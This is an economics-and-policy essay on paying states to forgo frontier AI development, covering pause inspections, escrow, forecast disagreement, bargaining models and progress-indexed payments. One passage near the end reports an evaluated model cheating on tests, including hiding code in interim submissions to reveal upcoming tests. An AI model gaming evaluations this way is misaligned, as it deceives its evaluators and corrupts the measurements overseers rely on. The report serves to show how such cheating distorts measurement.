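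The condition assumes that other states can still hurt a cheater after it succeeds. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the encounter does not help them, however much they value the future, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. If secretly reaching AGI let a state disarm or dominate the others, the threat of lost trade and cancelled payments would matter little to it. The others would have to respond before it reached AGI, and as the catch-up time falls, that leaves them less time than any of the deadlines above.

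### A pause with a shrinking response window

Gan calculates how quickly that time could run out when two rival countries pause together. Both stop trying to make their AI more capable but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its speed, so research capacity doubles every year.

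A secret programme that starts later therefore moves faster. If the follower begins at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it begins after one year of compliance, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. This is the response window, in which the leader must detect the programme and restart its own. The window halves in a little under two years, much faster than the catch-up time does in the latecomer's example, because the frontier does not move during the pause and Gan assumes rapid growth in chips.

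An inspection standard that was adequate at signing can thus become useless. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret programme will catch one in time if it begins at the start of the pause, but too late if it begins a year later, even though neither country's visible capability has changed.

Gan then asks how long both countries would keep paying for inspections. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one breaks out while the other waits, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. These payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 and control of what follows is worth 4, which the rivals split equally unless one breaks out. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Mutual compliance therefore gives each country 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2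 = 2.5. Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so the payoffs are illustrations.

Suppose inspectors would make m findings a month on average about a secret programme, and the window is w months. They will discover it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A country caught cheating ends up in a race, so it will comply if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw).

A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable. With a 12-month window, this takes 0.032 findings a month, or an average wait of 31 months. A breakout would still succeed 68% of the time, so a country that would not tolerate such odds would need stricter inspections.

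Inspections that produce m findings a month cost each country 27 × m. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month. The rate needed to deter cheating rises as the window shrinks, and it reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that date, but both countries would rather race than pay them. Even before then, both may race if each expects the other to.

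The original agreement holds until month 18.9, but changing its terms or conditions moves that date. If the two countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the agreement holds until month 25.5, because a catastrophe becomes less likely while both comply, which makes cooperation worth more and breaking out less tempting. With the original terms and inspections at half the cost, it holds through month 31.8. The model stops applying then, because the pause is due to end at month 36 and a cheat would no longer have time to catch up. If the leader needs a month to restart after cheating is discovered, the original agreement holds only until month 14.8. If inspections cost twice as much, the countries never agree.

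The dates also depend on how alike the rivals are. At the start, a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for an agreement at the original cost. Halving the cost would make one possible. If the leader's own secret programme also speeds up as chips accumulate, and a year of full-speed progress would give it a decisive lead, cooperation ends at month 12.4. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those of the scenario behind the model, an agreement only becomes workable after 6.1 months and fails after 10.4. Until safety research has made a race survivable, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible.

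The main version of the model leaves out discounting. It compares payoffs at the end of the pause, so a country that cheats loses as much from a late discovery as from an early one. If countries discounted future losses, a late discovery would deter them less, inspections would have to be stricter, and cooperation would end earlier. Gan therefore treats 18.9 months and the other figures as the latest dates for the chosen inputs. The effect is probably modest, since even a 10% discount rate takes less than a tenth off a loss that is at most a year away. A supplement to the paper adds discounting to the formula and varies the discount rate along with other inputs. The growth of computing power and the cost of inspections change the date most. If computing power doubles every three months, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

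The shrinking window is more credible than any of the dates. It follows from letting chips accumulate while capability stands still, and appears in every variant Gan tries that has a window. Limiting new chips should slow the shrinking, though the model takes chip growth as given. How much a successful breakout matters is less certain. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day and goes undetected overtakes the frozen frontier, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after its scheduled restart. Gan's dates therefore matter only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack. That may well be true for the United States and China, but it is less likely for a latecomer that has only just reached an old frontier.

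### Paying in a way that lasts

The simplest safeguard for an agreement based on payment is to make sure the recipient always has something left to lose by leaving. The table compares three ways of paying the latecomer from the first example, who signs thirty years before AGI. The lump sum and the yearly payments are the smallest that would persuade it to sign. The single late payment is large enough to keep it from leaving in year twenty, when its option is worth 70.5 at a discount rate of 3.5% and 36.8 at 10%. The payer discounts at 3%.

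| Form of payment | Left to lose in year 20, state at 3.5% | Left to lose in year 20, state at 10% | Cost to payer at signing, state at 3.5% | Cost to payer at signing, state at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum at signing | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 4.7 |
| Equal yearly payments until AGI | 15.1 | 3.1 | 35.4 | 9.8 |
| 100 on the day AGI arrives | 70.5 | 36.8 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

The lump sum is cheapest and suits a leader who expects to leave office soon, but it gives the payer no leverage over the recipient afterwards. Equal yearly payments provide some leverage, but the total still owed shrinks as AGI approaches, while the temptation to leave the agreement grows. They work especially badly for the impatient state, which would lose 3.1 and gain an option worth 36.8 by leaving in year twenty.

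Only the payment on arrival matches the temptation at that point, and it costs the payer the same for both states. Getting the impatient latecomer to keep its promise costs almost nine times the 4.7 needed to get it to sign. It is cheap at signing because it cares little about money thirty years away, and for the same reason the payer must promise it a large sum at that distance to influence it at all.

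Late payment shifts the risk of default to the recipient. The United States, for example, left its 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after three years. CNAS (2019) argues that Washington must ensure that countries receive the benefits they earned by restraining their nuclear programmes, and recommends that Congress and the executive consult more closely on such deals so that later sanctions do not undo them. A latecomer waiting thirty years for a payment of 100 would be relying on the United States to keep its promise through seven or eight presidential terms.

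The recipient's growing ability to restart can reassure it that the payments will continue. In Spaniel's (2019) model of nuclear bargaining, when building a weapon is neither too expensive nor certain to provoke an attack, the adversary offers concessions in line with the programme's value and the state accepts at once. The deal lasts because the adversary knows the state could build the weapon if the concessions stopped. Stafford and Trager's cash deals fail for the opposite reason, since the laggard falls so far behind that the leader can safely stop paying. As catch-up time falls, the payer's promise to keep paying therefore becomes more believable, but the recipient's promise of restraint becomes less so. Yearly payments might still work if both sides expected them to rise, but the payer could not calculate the total in advance.

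Escrow protects both sides better. The payer deposits the money with a third party at signing, and the third party releases it once the recipient has kept its promise or returns it if the recipient breaks it. At 3% interest, the payer would have to deposit 40.7 for the fund to reach 100 in thirty years. The impatient latecomer would value that fund at only 5.0, because it could not touch the money until then. If it instead received the interest every year and the original deposit at the end, it would value the arrangement at about 14, but by year twenty it would have only 23 left to lose, less than the 36.8 it could gain by leaving.

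Someone would also have to decide whether the recipient had cheated. If the money were held in the payer's own banking system, the payer could freeze it. A neutral holder would need inspection reports that both governments might prefer to keep secret. If the evidence were unclear, either decision could do great harm.

If AGI made every country far richer, a deposit of a fixed sum of money would also matter little by the time the recipient could collect it, and a state that had broken out successfully might not care about losing it. The account could instead hold shares in leading AI companies, so that its value would rise with the value of AGI, but the recipient would then depend on the companies it had agreed not to compete with.

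## What happens to a deal when forecasts differ or change?

Disagreement about when AGI will arrive can create or rule out a bargain, because the payer and the state each calculate their figures from their own forecasts.

### The room for a deal

Suppose that on the day AGI arrives, a state's restraint would be worth 100 to the payer and the prize would be worth 100 to the state, and that both discount at 3.5% a year. The payer's ceiling is then 100 × e^(−0.035T), where T is the number of years until the payer expects AGI. The table compares this ceiling with the prices of the two illustrative states, whose catch-up times are one year and ten years.

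| Payer expects AGI in | State expects AGI in | Payer's ceiling | Near-frontier state's price | Latecomer's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25 years | 84 | 42 | 38 |
| 5 years | 5 years | 84 | 83 | 33 |
| 25 years | 25 years | 42 | 42 | 38 |
| 25 years | 5 years | 42 | 83 | 33 |

If a payer expects AGI in 5 years and a near-frontier state expects it in 25, both would gain from a deal at any sum between 42 and 84. If they swapped forecasts, the state would want at least 83, but the payer would give no more than 42. When they agree on the date, the most the payer would give is almost the same as the least the state would accept, so neither gains much from a deal.

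That near-tie arises because restraint and the prize have equal value in the example. If restraint is worth W to the payer and the prize is worth V to a near-frontier state, a deal is possible when the state expects AGI more than ln(V/W)/r years later than the payer does. A payer that valued restraint at 80 would need a gap of at least 6.4 years. One that valued it at 150 could make a deal even if it expected AGI up to 11.6 years later than the state did.

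The latecomer's forecast barely changes its price, which is 33 or 38. But the payer's ceiling of 84 is too high here, because the latecomer might never have reached the frontier. A payer that expects AGI in 5 years and accepts the formula's 39% chance of the latecomer succeeding should offer no more than 33. If the latecomer expects AGI in 25 years and wants 38, the deal fails, although the same pair of forecasts helped the near-frontier state. For the deal to succeed, the payer would have to believe that a latecomer's AGI would harm the payer more than it would benefit the latecomer.

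### What a payer could justify spending

Economists have tried to estimate what reducing AI risk is worth in dollars. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses this reasoning to work out how much of its income a society should spend to reduce a one-time risk of extinction.

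In Jones's main case, the danger is 1% and comes ten years from now. Unlimited spending could remove half of it, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year until the danger arrives. When Jones ran ten million simulations with other values, the average was 8.1%, but in a third of them the best policy was to spend nothing, because the danger was small or money did little to reduce it. Paying a country for restraint would similarly do little to reduce the danger if other countries kept racing regardless.

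Jones's figures cover everything a society might do about AI risk, but a payer buying one country's restraint needs to know how much that restraint alone would reduce the danger. Nobody has a good estimate. For illustration, the table assumes it would lower the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. It multiplies that by 340 million Americans and by Jones's value of a life, which is lower the later the danger comes, because people alive now will have fewer years left to lose. The last column uses a tenth of that value.

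| Danger arrives in | Jones's best yearly spending, share of output | Ceiling for one state's restraint | Ceiling at a tenth of the value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16.9% | $2.8 trillion | $280 billion |
| 10 years | 15.8% | $2.3 trillion | $230 billion |
| 20 years | 10.2% | $1.4 trillion | $140 billion |

A payer that expects the danger in 5 years can justify paying twice as much for the same promise as one that expects it in 20. In Jones's model, a nearer danger raises yearly safety spending but lowers the total, because the spending has fewer years to work. A promise of restraint can take effect without years of accumulated spending, so the total payment for it can rise as the danger gets closer.

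The lower value comes from Chevalier (2025), *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones that looks at what the United States has spent on a danger that could kill everyone. She estimates that about $3 billion of asteroid defence cut each American's chance of dying in an impact over ten years by 12 in a million. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, against the $7.5 million Jones uses for a danger ten years away. Her estimate depends on rough guesses about how well the defences work, but it is probably a better guide than the official value of life to what a legislature would approve.

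Chevalier also expects countries in a coalition to leave the spending to one another, because any reduction in the risk of extinction benefits even those that paid nothing. She warns that if rich countries accept costly limits on AI, others might deliberately raise the risk. For example, a state that hoped to be paid for restraint could expand its laboratory before the talks began.

### What an offer gives away

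The gap in forecasts that makes a deal possible may close once the two sides start talking. In the first example, a payer would offer 60 only if it expected AGI within 14.6 years, because a later date would put its ceiling below 60. A near-frontier state that had expected AGI in 25 years can infer this from the offer. If it trusts the payer's judgement completely and adopts the payer's date, its own price rises to at least 60 and it refuses. The same happens with every offer the payer could sensibly make. Economists have proved similar results about financial markets, where a trader's willingness to buy can be a reason not to sell.

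The deal would still go ahead if the state only partly trusted the payer's forecast. If it gave the two dates equal weight, it would expect AGI in 19.8 years and its price would be 50, so it would still accept the 60. It might also attribute the offer to something other than a short timeline, such as greater fear of accidents or more patience. But a payer whose own companies lead in AI probably knows things about their progress that the state does not, so its offer is hard to ignore.

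A latecomer is easier to deal with in this respect. At a 3.5% discount rate, its price never exceeds 46, whatever AGI date it expects, so it should accept any offer above 46 regardless of what it learns from the offer.

The payer can learn from the state's price too. A state that asks for only 42 reveals that it thinks AGI is far off, and a payer that respects the state's advisers may then lower the most it will pay. A mediator could collect a sealed figure from each side and announce only whether a deal was possible, but if one was, the state would still learn that the payer valued its restraint more than the state did.

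Some differences between forecasts will probably last, since forecasters who have read the same public evidence still disagree by two decades about when AGI will arrive. Governments can also disagree about how strong each of them will be next year, and game theorists have studied whether this kind of optimism prevents deals. In an example from Ali (2006), two players are each certain of making the final offer and keeping everything. If the final round is a year away and both discount at 3.5%, each demands about 97 of the 100 they are dividing, so they cannot agree today.

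The example depends on there being only one more round. Yildiz proves in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* that if both sides stay optimistic for long enough, they will settle at once. Each side knows the other will be just as stubborn in later years, so neither can expect much from waiting. In *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004), a player has a reason to hold out if it thinks events will soon prove it right and the other side will learn from them. Patient players may hold out for a very long time.

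For restraint, this means that whether the two sides wait or sign depends partly on which of them expects AGI sooner. The payer that expects AGI in 25 years and the near-frontier state that expects it in 5 have no deal today. The state thinks two more years of startling models will persuade the payer that AGI is near and raise the payer's ceiling to 90. The payer thinks two quiet years will lower the state's price to about 45. Both are content to wait. If the forecasts are swapped, each side expects the other to adopt its view and its own terms to get worse as a result, so both should hurry to sign.

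### Patience and hard bargaining

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts that patience makes promises easier to keep but argues that it also makes agreements harder to reach. The terms of a lasting agreement matter for years, so a government that puts more value on the future has more reason to hold out for better terms.

His model has two stages. Two states first choose between two possible deals, each preferring a different one, and both bear the cost of having no agreement until one gives way. Then they carry out the chosen deal, each tempted to cheat. The average delay in the first stage, if the dispute is not settled at once, is

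(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x and y are the yearly values of the two deals to the state that prefers x, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses every year without an agreement.

In Fearon's example, a side gets 1 a year from the better deal and 0 from the worse one, and each side loses 5 a year while there is no deal. Leaders who discount at 10% a year take one year on average to agree, with a 63% chance of agreeing within a year. At 3.5%, the same formula gives an average of 2.9 years and a 30% chance of agreeing within a year.

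Delays grow when neither side knows how much the other loses without a deal, because each can hold out to prove that it can bear the wait. In a version of his model where the yearly loss is anywhere between 1 and 2, and each government knows only its own, Fearon finds an average wait of roughly 1/r years, where r is the discount rate. That is about 11 years at 10% and 31 years at 3.5%, longer than the time to AGI in most forecasts.

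In this model, states settle sooner when they have less time to enjoy the gains. Two governments that expect AGI in three years, and want only to get through those years safely, would have little reason to spend two of them arguing. If the agreement also decided who would benefit from AGI for generations, the stakes would last much longer, and the governments might argue for longer too.

Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon interprets this as a government choosing an expensive arms race because it expected its rival to concede first. Inspection was also an obstacle until satellites let each side count the other's missiles in the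 1960s. The two governments then bargained seriously, mostly over which weapons to count and how many each could have. Better ways of checking data centres might similarly move AI talks on to the terms of a deal, without making those terms any easier to agree on.

He admits that he could not measure leaders' discount rates or test the theory systematically. The long delays also depend on the assumption that only two deals are possible. Theorists reach conflicting results when governments can offer any amount in between, as they can with money. The model may fit better where the parties have no middle option, for instance over whether foreign inspectors may enter a national laboratory.

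Bargaining over money that both sides understand fully is the subject of Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each round of delay makes it worth less to them. If d₁ and d₂ are the fractions of its value that the sum keeps for each player from one round to the next, the player who proposes first gets

(1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

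of the total, and the other accepts at once. Patience causes no delay here but earns a larger share.

In the first example, the two sides bargain over the range between 42, the least the state would accept, and 84, the most the payer would pay. If both discount at 3.5% and make one offer a year, with the payer going first, they split the range almost equally and the state receives about 62. If the state discounted at 10% instead, its minimum would fall to 8 and the payer would take three-quarters of the wider range, leaving the state with about 27. This treats the range as fixed during the talks, although the minimum and maximum would both rise as AGI approached.

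A payer's leader who may soon lose office would have the weaker bargaining position. If that leader discounts at 15.5%, the rate used earlier for an insecure leader, and the other state discounts at 3.5%, the leader would keep only about a fifth of the gain from a deal. Rubinstein also considers players who lose a fixed amount each round instead of a percentage. If the proposer loses less per round than the other player, it gets the whole gain. If it loses more, it gets only an amount equal to the other player's loss per round. A payer that grew more frightened with every month of talks could therefore end up paying nearly its full ceiling.

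People do not bargain quite like this. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, a laboratory study with players of unequal patience, found that fairness and learning from earlier rounds mattered as well as calculation, and that players tended to refuse lopsided offers. A government that had to defend the terms at home would probably refuse such offers even more often.

### Signing before anyone knows who will win

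*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that rivals can have reason to make a deal even when they share the same uncertain forecast. In its example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining an overwhelming advantage from AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both are cautious enough to value going from 1 unit to 10 as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

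Each country would then swap its gamble for a guaranteed 100 units, and an even split would give it 5,000. After each receives its minimum of 100, 9,800 units remain to share. This surplus shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer, to about 6,000 when one side has a 90% chance of winning and about 880 when it has a 99% chance. Together, the two countries should therefore expect to lose by waiting. The stronger side might prefer to wait for a better share, but the weaker side can persuade it to sign now by offering it some of the surplus that delay would destroy.

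The even split can also survive considerable mutual overconfidence. If each country thought it had a 90% chance of winning, it would value its gamble at about 4,000 units and still prefer the 5,000 from the split. If each put its chances at 95%, it would value the gamble at about 6,300 and the deal would fail.

These results depend heavily on how cautious governments are. Before discounting, a 50% chance of winning 100 is worth 50 under the pricing formula but only about 1 under Forethought's assumption. It would be worth about 25 under a milder form of caution, where satisfaction rises with the square root of resources. A state that dreads losing the race would therefore accept much less for its restraint than the earlier tables suggest, provided the agreement protected it from the winner.

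The main argument against early deals is that people may sign away something enormously valuable before they understand it. Forethought gives the example of the vouchers that Russia issued to its citizens in the 1990s as shares in the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Similarly, if a near-frontier state sold permanent restraint for 42 because its advisers expected AGI in 25 years, and AGI came in 5, it would have received half the real price. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, and letting the parties cancel a deal that was plainly unwise given what they could have known when they signed it. A government could limit its own commitment by selling only part of its freedom to develop AI.

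The commitment problem is at least as serious an obstacle. Forethought hopes the two powers could grow at the same pace, so that neither gains a decisive lead, or build AI systems to enforce the terms on both. Secret progress by either power could defeat the first approach, and nobody has tried the second.

### When the seller's alternative improves

A state's forecast can also change after it signs a deal. If a near-frontier state moves its AGI forecast from 25 years away to 5, the price it would ask for the same promise roughly doubles, from 42 to 83. Evidence about how sellers behave after such a change has to come from outside AI.

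The US Conservation Reserve Program offers some evidence. Since the mid-1980s, it has paid landowners a yearly rent to keep fragile cropland out of production for at least ten years. Corn and soybean prices more than doubled between 2006 and 2012, according to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' lobby. Planting became much more attractive, while the contracts still paid the agreed rent. Land in the programme fell from 36.8 million acres in 2007 to 25.6 million by December 2013, according to *Conservation Reserve Program annual payments, 2001-2014* (Claassen, 2014). In *U.S. Program that Pays Farmers to Idle Cropland Shrinks to 25-year Low*, Reuters attributed the decline to several years of very high crop prices.

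Congress also lowered the limit on the programme's size to 32 million acres from October 2009. That limit can explain at most 4.8 million of the 11.2 million acres lost by the end of 2013, because enrolment then fell well below it. FERN, a news organisation that covers food and farming, reports 29.5 million acres enrolled in 2012 and 26.8 million in 2013. The 2014 farm law cut the limit further, to 24 million acres by 2017, but it cannot have caused the earlier fall.

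The pattern partly repeated in 2022, when the war in Ukraine raised crop prices. Northern Ag Network's *More Acres Leaving CRP Despite USDA Goals to Grow the Program* reported that officials expected 3.4 million acres to leave that September, although the enrolment limit was rising and they wanted more land. But the USDA Economic Research Service's *After peaking in 2007, land enrolled in the Conservation Reserve Program* reported that total enrolment began to grow again that year, so crop prices were not the only influence. The rent offered and the kinds of land the government would accept probably mattered too.

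Most of these farmers do not seem to have broken their promises. *Conservation Reserve Program Acreage To Decline*, a 2008 government article, reported that contracts on 13.9 million acres were due to expire by the end of 2011, so many landowners could decline to renew. The programme is therefore better evidence about what sellers do when a contract ends than about whether they break one early. A state that became dissatisfied with a permanent agreement could not wait for it to expire, and would have to break its word or ask for more compensation.

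The consequences of leaving also differ. When one farmer leaves, the others have little reason to follow, and the government can rent the field again when corn is less profitable. If a state resumed frontier development, others might rejoin the race, and the payer could not undo what the state's engineers had learned in the meantime.

Payers can lose interest too, as Congress did when it lowered the limit. If a payer signs expecting AGI in 5 years and later expects it in 25, its ceiling falls from 84 to 42. A payer that had agreed to 60 would then regret the deal, and it could stop paying instalments but could not take back a lump sum. A payer that closely followed the AI Futures Project's revisions might have wanted to cancel an agreement and then restore it within about a year. Tying each payment to measured progress in AI would make some of these changes automatic, if both sides could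 agree on what to measure.

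## Can payment be tied to observed AI progress?

Under a milestone-contingent payment, the payer promises to add money whenever AI reaches an agreed level of progress. A state that accepted a price for restraint when AGI looked distant then has less reason to leave the agreement if AGI turns out to be close.

### Building the contract

The state earns a base payment by signing the contract. The payer owes a specified additional amount when an index of AI progress reaches each trigger level. A cap limits the payer's total bill. A body, preferably one that neither side controls, has to declare the index's value.

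Suppose a payer and a near-frontier state both accept that AGI is 15 years away. At a 3.5% discount rate, the state's price is 59. The payer puts that sum in escrow, where it earns interest for the state, but the state forfeits the money if it breaks its promise. A month later, after a series of startling new models, both sides conclude that AGI is only 5 years away. The state would now ask 83, so the payer owes a top-up of 24.

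The contract should record the accepted arrival date as a calendar year. If ten quiet years pass and the forecast never changes, AGI will also be 5 years away and the price will also be 83. But at 3.5% interest the 59 in escrow will have grown to 84, and the payer owes nothing. If the accepted date changes t years after signing, the amount due is

top-up = P(new date) − P(old date) × e^(rt),

or zero if the result is negative. If the news comes five years after signing, when both sides still thought AGI was ten years off, the top-up is 83 − 70, or about 13.

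The table shows how each state's price would change if the accepted date moved soon after signing.

| AGI now accepted to be | Near-frontier state's price | Change since signing | Latecomer's price | Change since signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years away | 42 | −17 | 38 | −8 |
| 15 years away (at signing) | 59 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| 10 years away | 70 | +11 | 45 | −1 |
| 5 years away | 83 | +24 | 33 | −13 |
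| 3 years away | 86 | +26 | 23 | −23 |

With the prize fixed at 100, the near-frontier state's price never rises above 86, so it loses nothing by accepting a cap of 27 on top-ups. The cap would matter only if the prize grew.

The latecomer's price is already close to its peak, so news about when AGI will arrive can hardly raise it. If a payer gave every country the same contract, it would pay the latecomer 70 for a promise the latecomer would by then sell for 33. The latecomer needs protection only against news that it could catch up faster than it thought.

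### Who carries which risk

The top-up insures the state against having sold too cheaply, and the payer takes on the risk that AGI comes early. The payer may be well placed to bear that risk. If restraint will be worth 100 to the payer on the day AGI arrives, the news that raises the state's price from 59 to 83 also raises the most the payer would pay from 59 to 84. A payer whose own companies lead in AI would probably also be richer by then.

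A top-up can also make a deal possible when differing forecasts would otherwise prevent one. A payer that expects AGI in 25 years will give at most 42, while a near-frontier state that expects it in 5 wants at least 83. Suppose each is 90% sure of its own forecast and both expect evidence to settle the question soon. Allowing for the chance of being wrong, the payer would give up to 46 on average and the state would want at least 79. If the payer offers 42 now and another 42 if the short forecast proves right, it expects to spend 46 and the state expects to receive 79. Both would be just willing to sign, and both would gain if the payer valued restraint slightly more.

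The two sides could bet more heavily, with 36 paid now and 60 more if the short forecast proves right. The payer would then expect to spend 42 and the state would expect to receive 90, so both would think they had done well. But if the short forecast did prove right, the payer would owe 96 for a promise worth 84 to it, and it might default. The cap should therefore keep the payer's total bill below what restraint would be worth to it in that case.

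Both sides still bear the risk that the index will not match the true outlook, which insurers call basis risk. A farmer faces the same risk if his drought insurance pays out based on a rain gauge in the next valley.

### Debts that grow with the economy

Governments have already tied large payments to a disputed measure of progress through GDP-linked warrants, securities that pay out when the issuing country's economy does well. Argentina attached some to its 2005 restructuring of about $94 billion of debt because some creditors thought its growth forecasts were too gloomy, according to the English Court of Appeal's judgment in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024). The warrants let Argentina and its creditors sign without agreeing on a forecast.

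Argentina owes holders of its GDP warrants a payment for any year in which GDP exceeds a level fixed in advance and grows faster than the fixed levels imply. The payment is 5% of the excess, and total payments cannot exceed 48% of the warrants' face value. The GDP figures come from INDEC, a statistics bureau attached to Argentina's economy ministry, so Argentina produces the data that determine what it owes.

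Statisticians measure growth at the prices of a base year, which they are supposed to update every five to ten years. In 2014 INDEC, Argentina's statistics agency, moved from 1993 prices to 2004 prices. It had good reason to, since the International Monetary Fund had complained that the old method overstated output. But the two methods can give very different growth rates. For 2008, growth was 6.76% in the old series and 3.10% in the new one.

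For 2013, the new series showed growth of 2.93%. The government adjusted its table once, got a bar of 3.22%, and announced that it owed nothing. The investors argued that the contract required a new adjustment every year, which would give the same result as still measuring GDP in 1993 prices. Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the restructuring for Argentina, said publicly that the right bar was about 1.38%.

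39 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities* (2024) reports that a judge awarded the warrant holders €1.33 billion and that the Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal in June 2024. The appeal judges found the wording clear. Both sides accepted that Argentina had an unwritten duty to publish whatever data the contract needed. The court read this as a duty to publish GDP in 1993 prices until the warrants expire in 2035, which experts on both sides agreed no statistical office had ever done. The UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal. Buenos Aires Times' *Milei officials rage at opponents as UK court rules against Argentina* reports that the cabinet chief blamed an earlier government for manipulating the data.

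The ruling didn't end the dispute. Argentina published the missing figures, but the investors claim in Palladian Partners' *Application Notice* (2026) that the new series starts more than 12.5% below the level the court had found for 2013. They argue that joining it to the old series would imply a recession of over 8% that year, which nobody says happened. The court has yet to decide the claim. The investors' law firm, Quinn Emanuel, says in its *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026) that about €1.6 billion of the original award remains unpaid, and the investors are claiming another €1.58 billion for 2017, 2021 and 2022.

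A separate New York suit seeks at least $5 billion. A judge narrowed it in September 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Argentina Fails to Stop Suit Over GDP-Linked Securities Payments*, 2025), and hedge funds filed a new complaint in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Hedge Funds Revive Dispute Over Argentina GDP-Linked Securities*, 2026). Argentina refused in December 2014 to make the payment for 2013, and most of it was still unpaid more than eleven years later. Some forecasts put AGI less than eleven years away, and two governments in a dispute over restraint would have no equivalent of the Court of Appeal to settle it.

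Ukraine's warrants failed for a different reason. They paid out on yearly growth, even when the economy was only recovering from a collapse. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Ukraine announces successful restructuring of GDP-linked warrants*, holders received 15% of any yearly growth between 3% and 4% and 40% of any growth above that, provided GDP exceeded $125.4 billion. The Russian invasion shrank the economy by nearly 30% in 2022. Growth of 5.3% in 2023 then gave holders a claim for $665 million, although the economy was still about a quarter smaller than before the war.

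After 2025 the payouts on Ukraine's GDP-linked warrants had no cap, and the Ministry of Finance estimated that they could reach between $6 billion and $20 billion by 2041. The ministry had left the warrants out of its 2024 debt deal because they were so complicated. Retiring them took months of talks, in which hedge funds held out for better terms, according to UNN, a Ukrainian news agency. Holders of 99% of the warrants accepted a swap into ordinary bonds, above the 75% needed to bind everyone. The bonds' interest rate rises to 7.25%, and holders also received some cash, according to the Financial Express. The ministry's *Ukraine Completes the Restructuring of GDP-Linked Warrants* records that the exchange settled on 24 December 2025. Ukraine gave $3.5 billion of new bonds for warrants with a face value of $2.6 billion, so ending the formula was expensive too.

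An AI index could rebound in the same way. If leading companies withheld their best models for a year, public scores would stall and then jump on release, and a contract that rewarded yearly growth would pay out on the jump. Payment triggers should therefore depend on the highest level the index has reached.

### Choosing what to measure

METR's time horizon is the most obvious measure to tie payment to, because forecasters already rely on it. It is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Suppose the payer owes 8 when the best model's horizon reaches a working day of 8 hours, 16 at a working week of 40 hours, and the full 24 at a working month of 160 hours. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three different horizons, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

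| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range | Top-up owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 16 |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | | 24 |

In one run, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the tests it would face. METR says the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. It considers none of the three figures robust, so its staff used their judgement to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on other scores that OpenAI supplied.

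METR (2026) also rebased its own measure in January 2026, when it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes without any change to the model, so it would have crossed a three-hour trigger that day. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

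The English court's remedy would not work here because a test that the best models have almost finished cannot measure further progress, whereas INDEC can go on calculating GDP in 1993 prices indefinitely. By February, METR (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that readings above 16 hours were unreliable, so only the first of the three triggers falls within the range it trusts. METR also skips some releases for lack of capacity, and the same page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models it had not measured.

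Developers can influence the measurement too, since they decide which version of an unreleased model METR may test and when. METR's agreement with OpenAI gave OpenAI a legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. But if the developer's own government were the payer, the government and the developer might both prefer a low measurement.

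Epoch's Capabilities Index would still work if any single test were lost, but no score on it corresponds to AGI. Two indices may also share errors. For example, Epoch AI's benchmark page *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR's analysis.

Single benchmarks stop being useful soonest. Suppose a contract set payment triggers at 25%, 50% and 75% on one set of hard mathematics problems. If the best model went from solving 5% of them to nearly all within two years, the payer would owe the full top-up and the benchmark could no longer track progress, even if AGI were still many years away.

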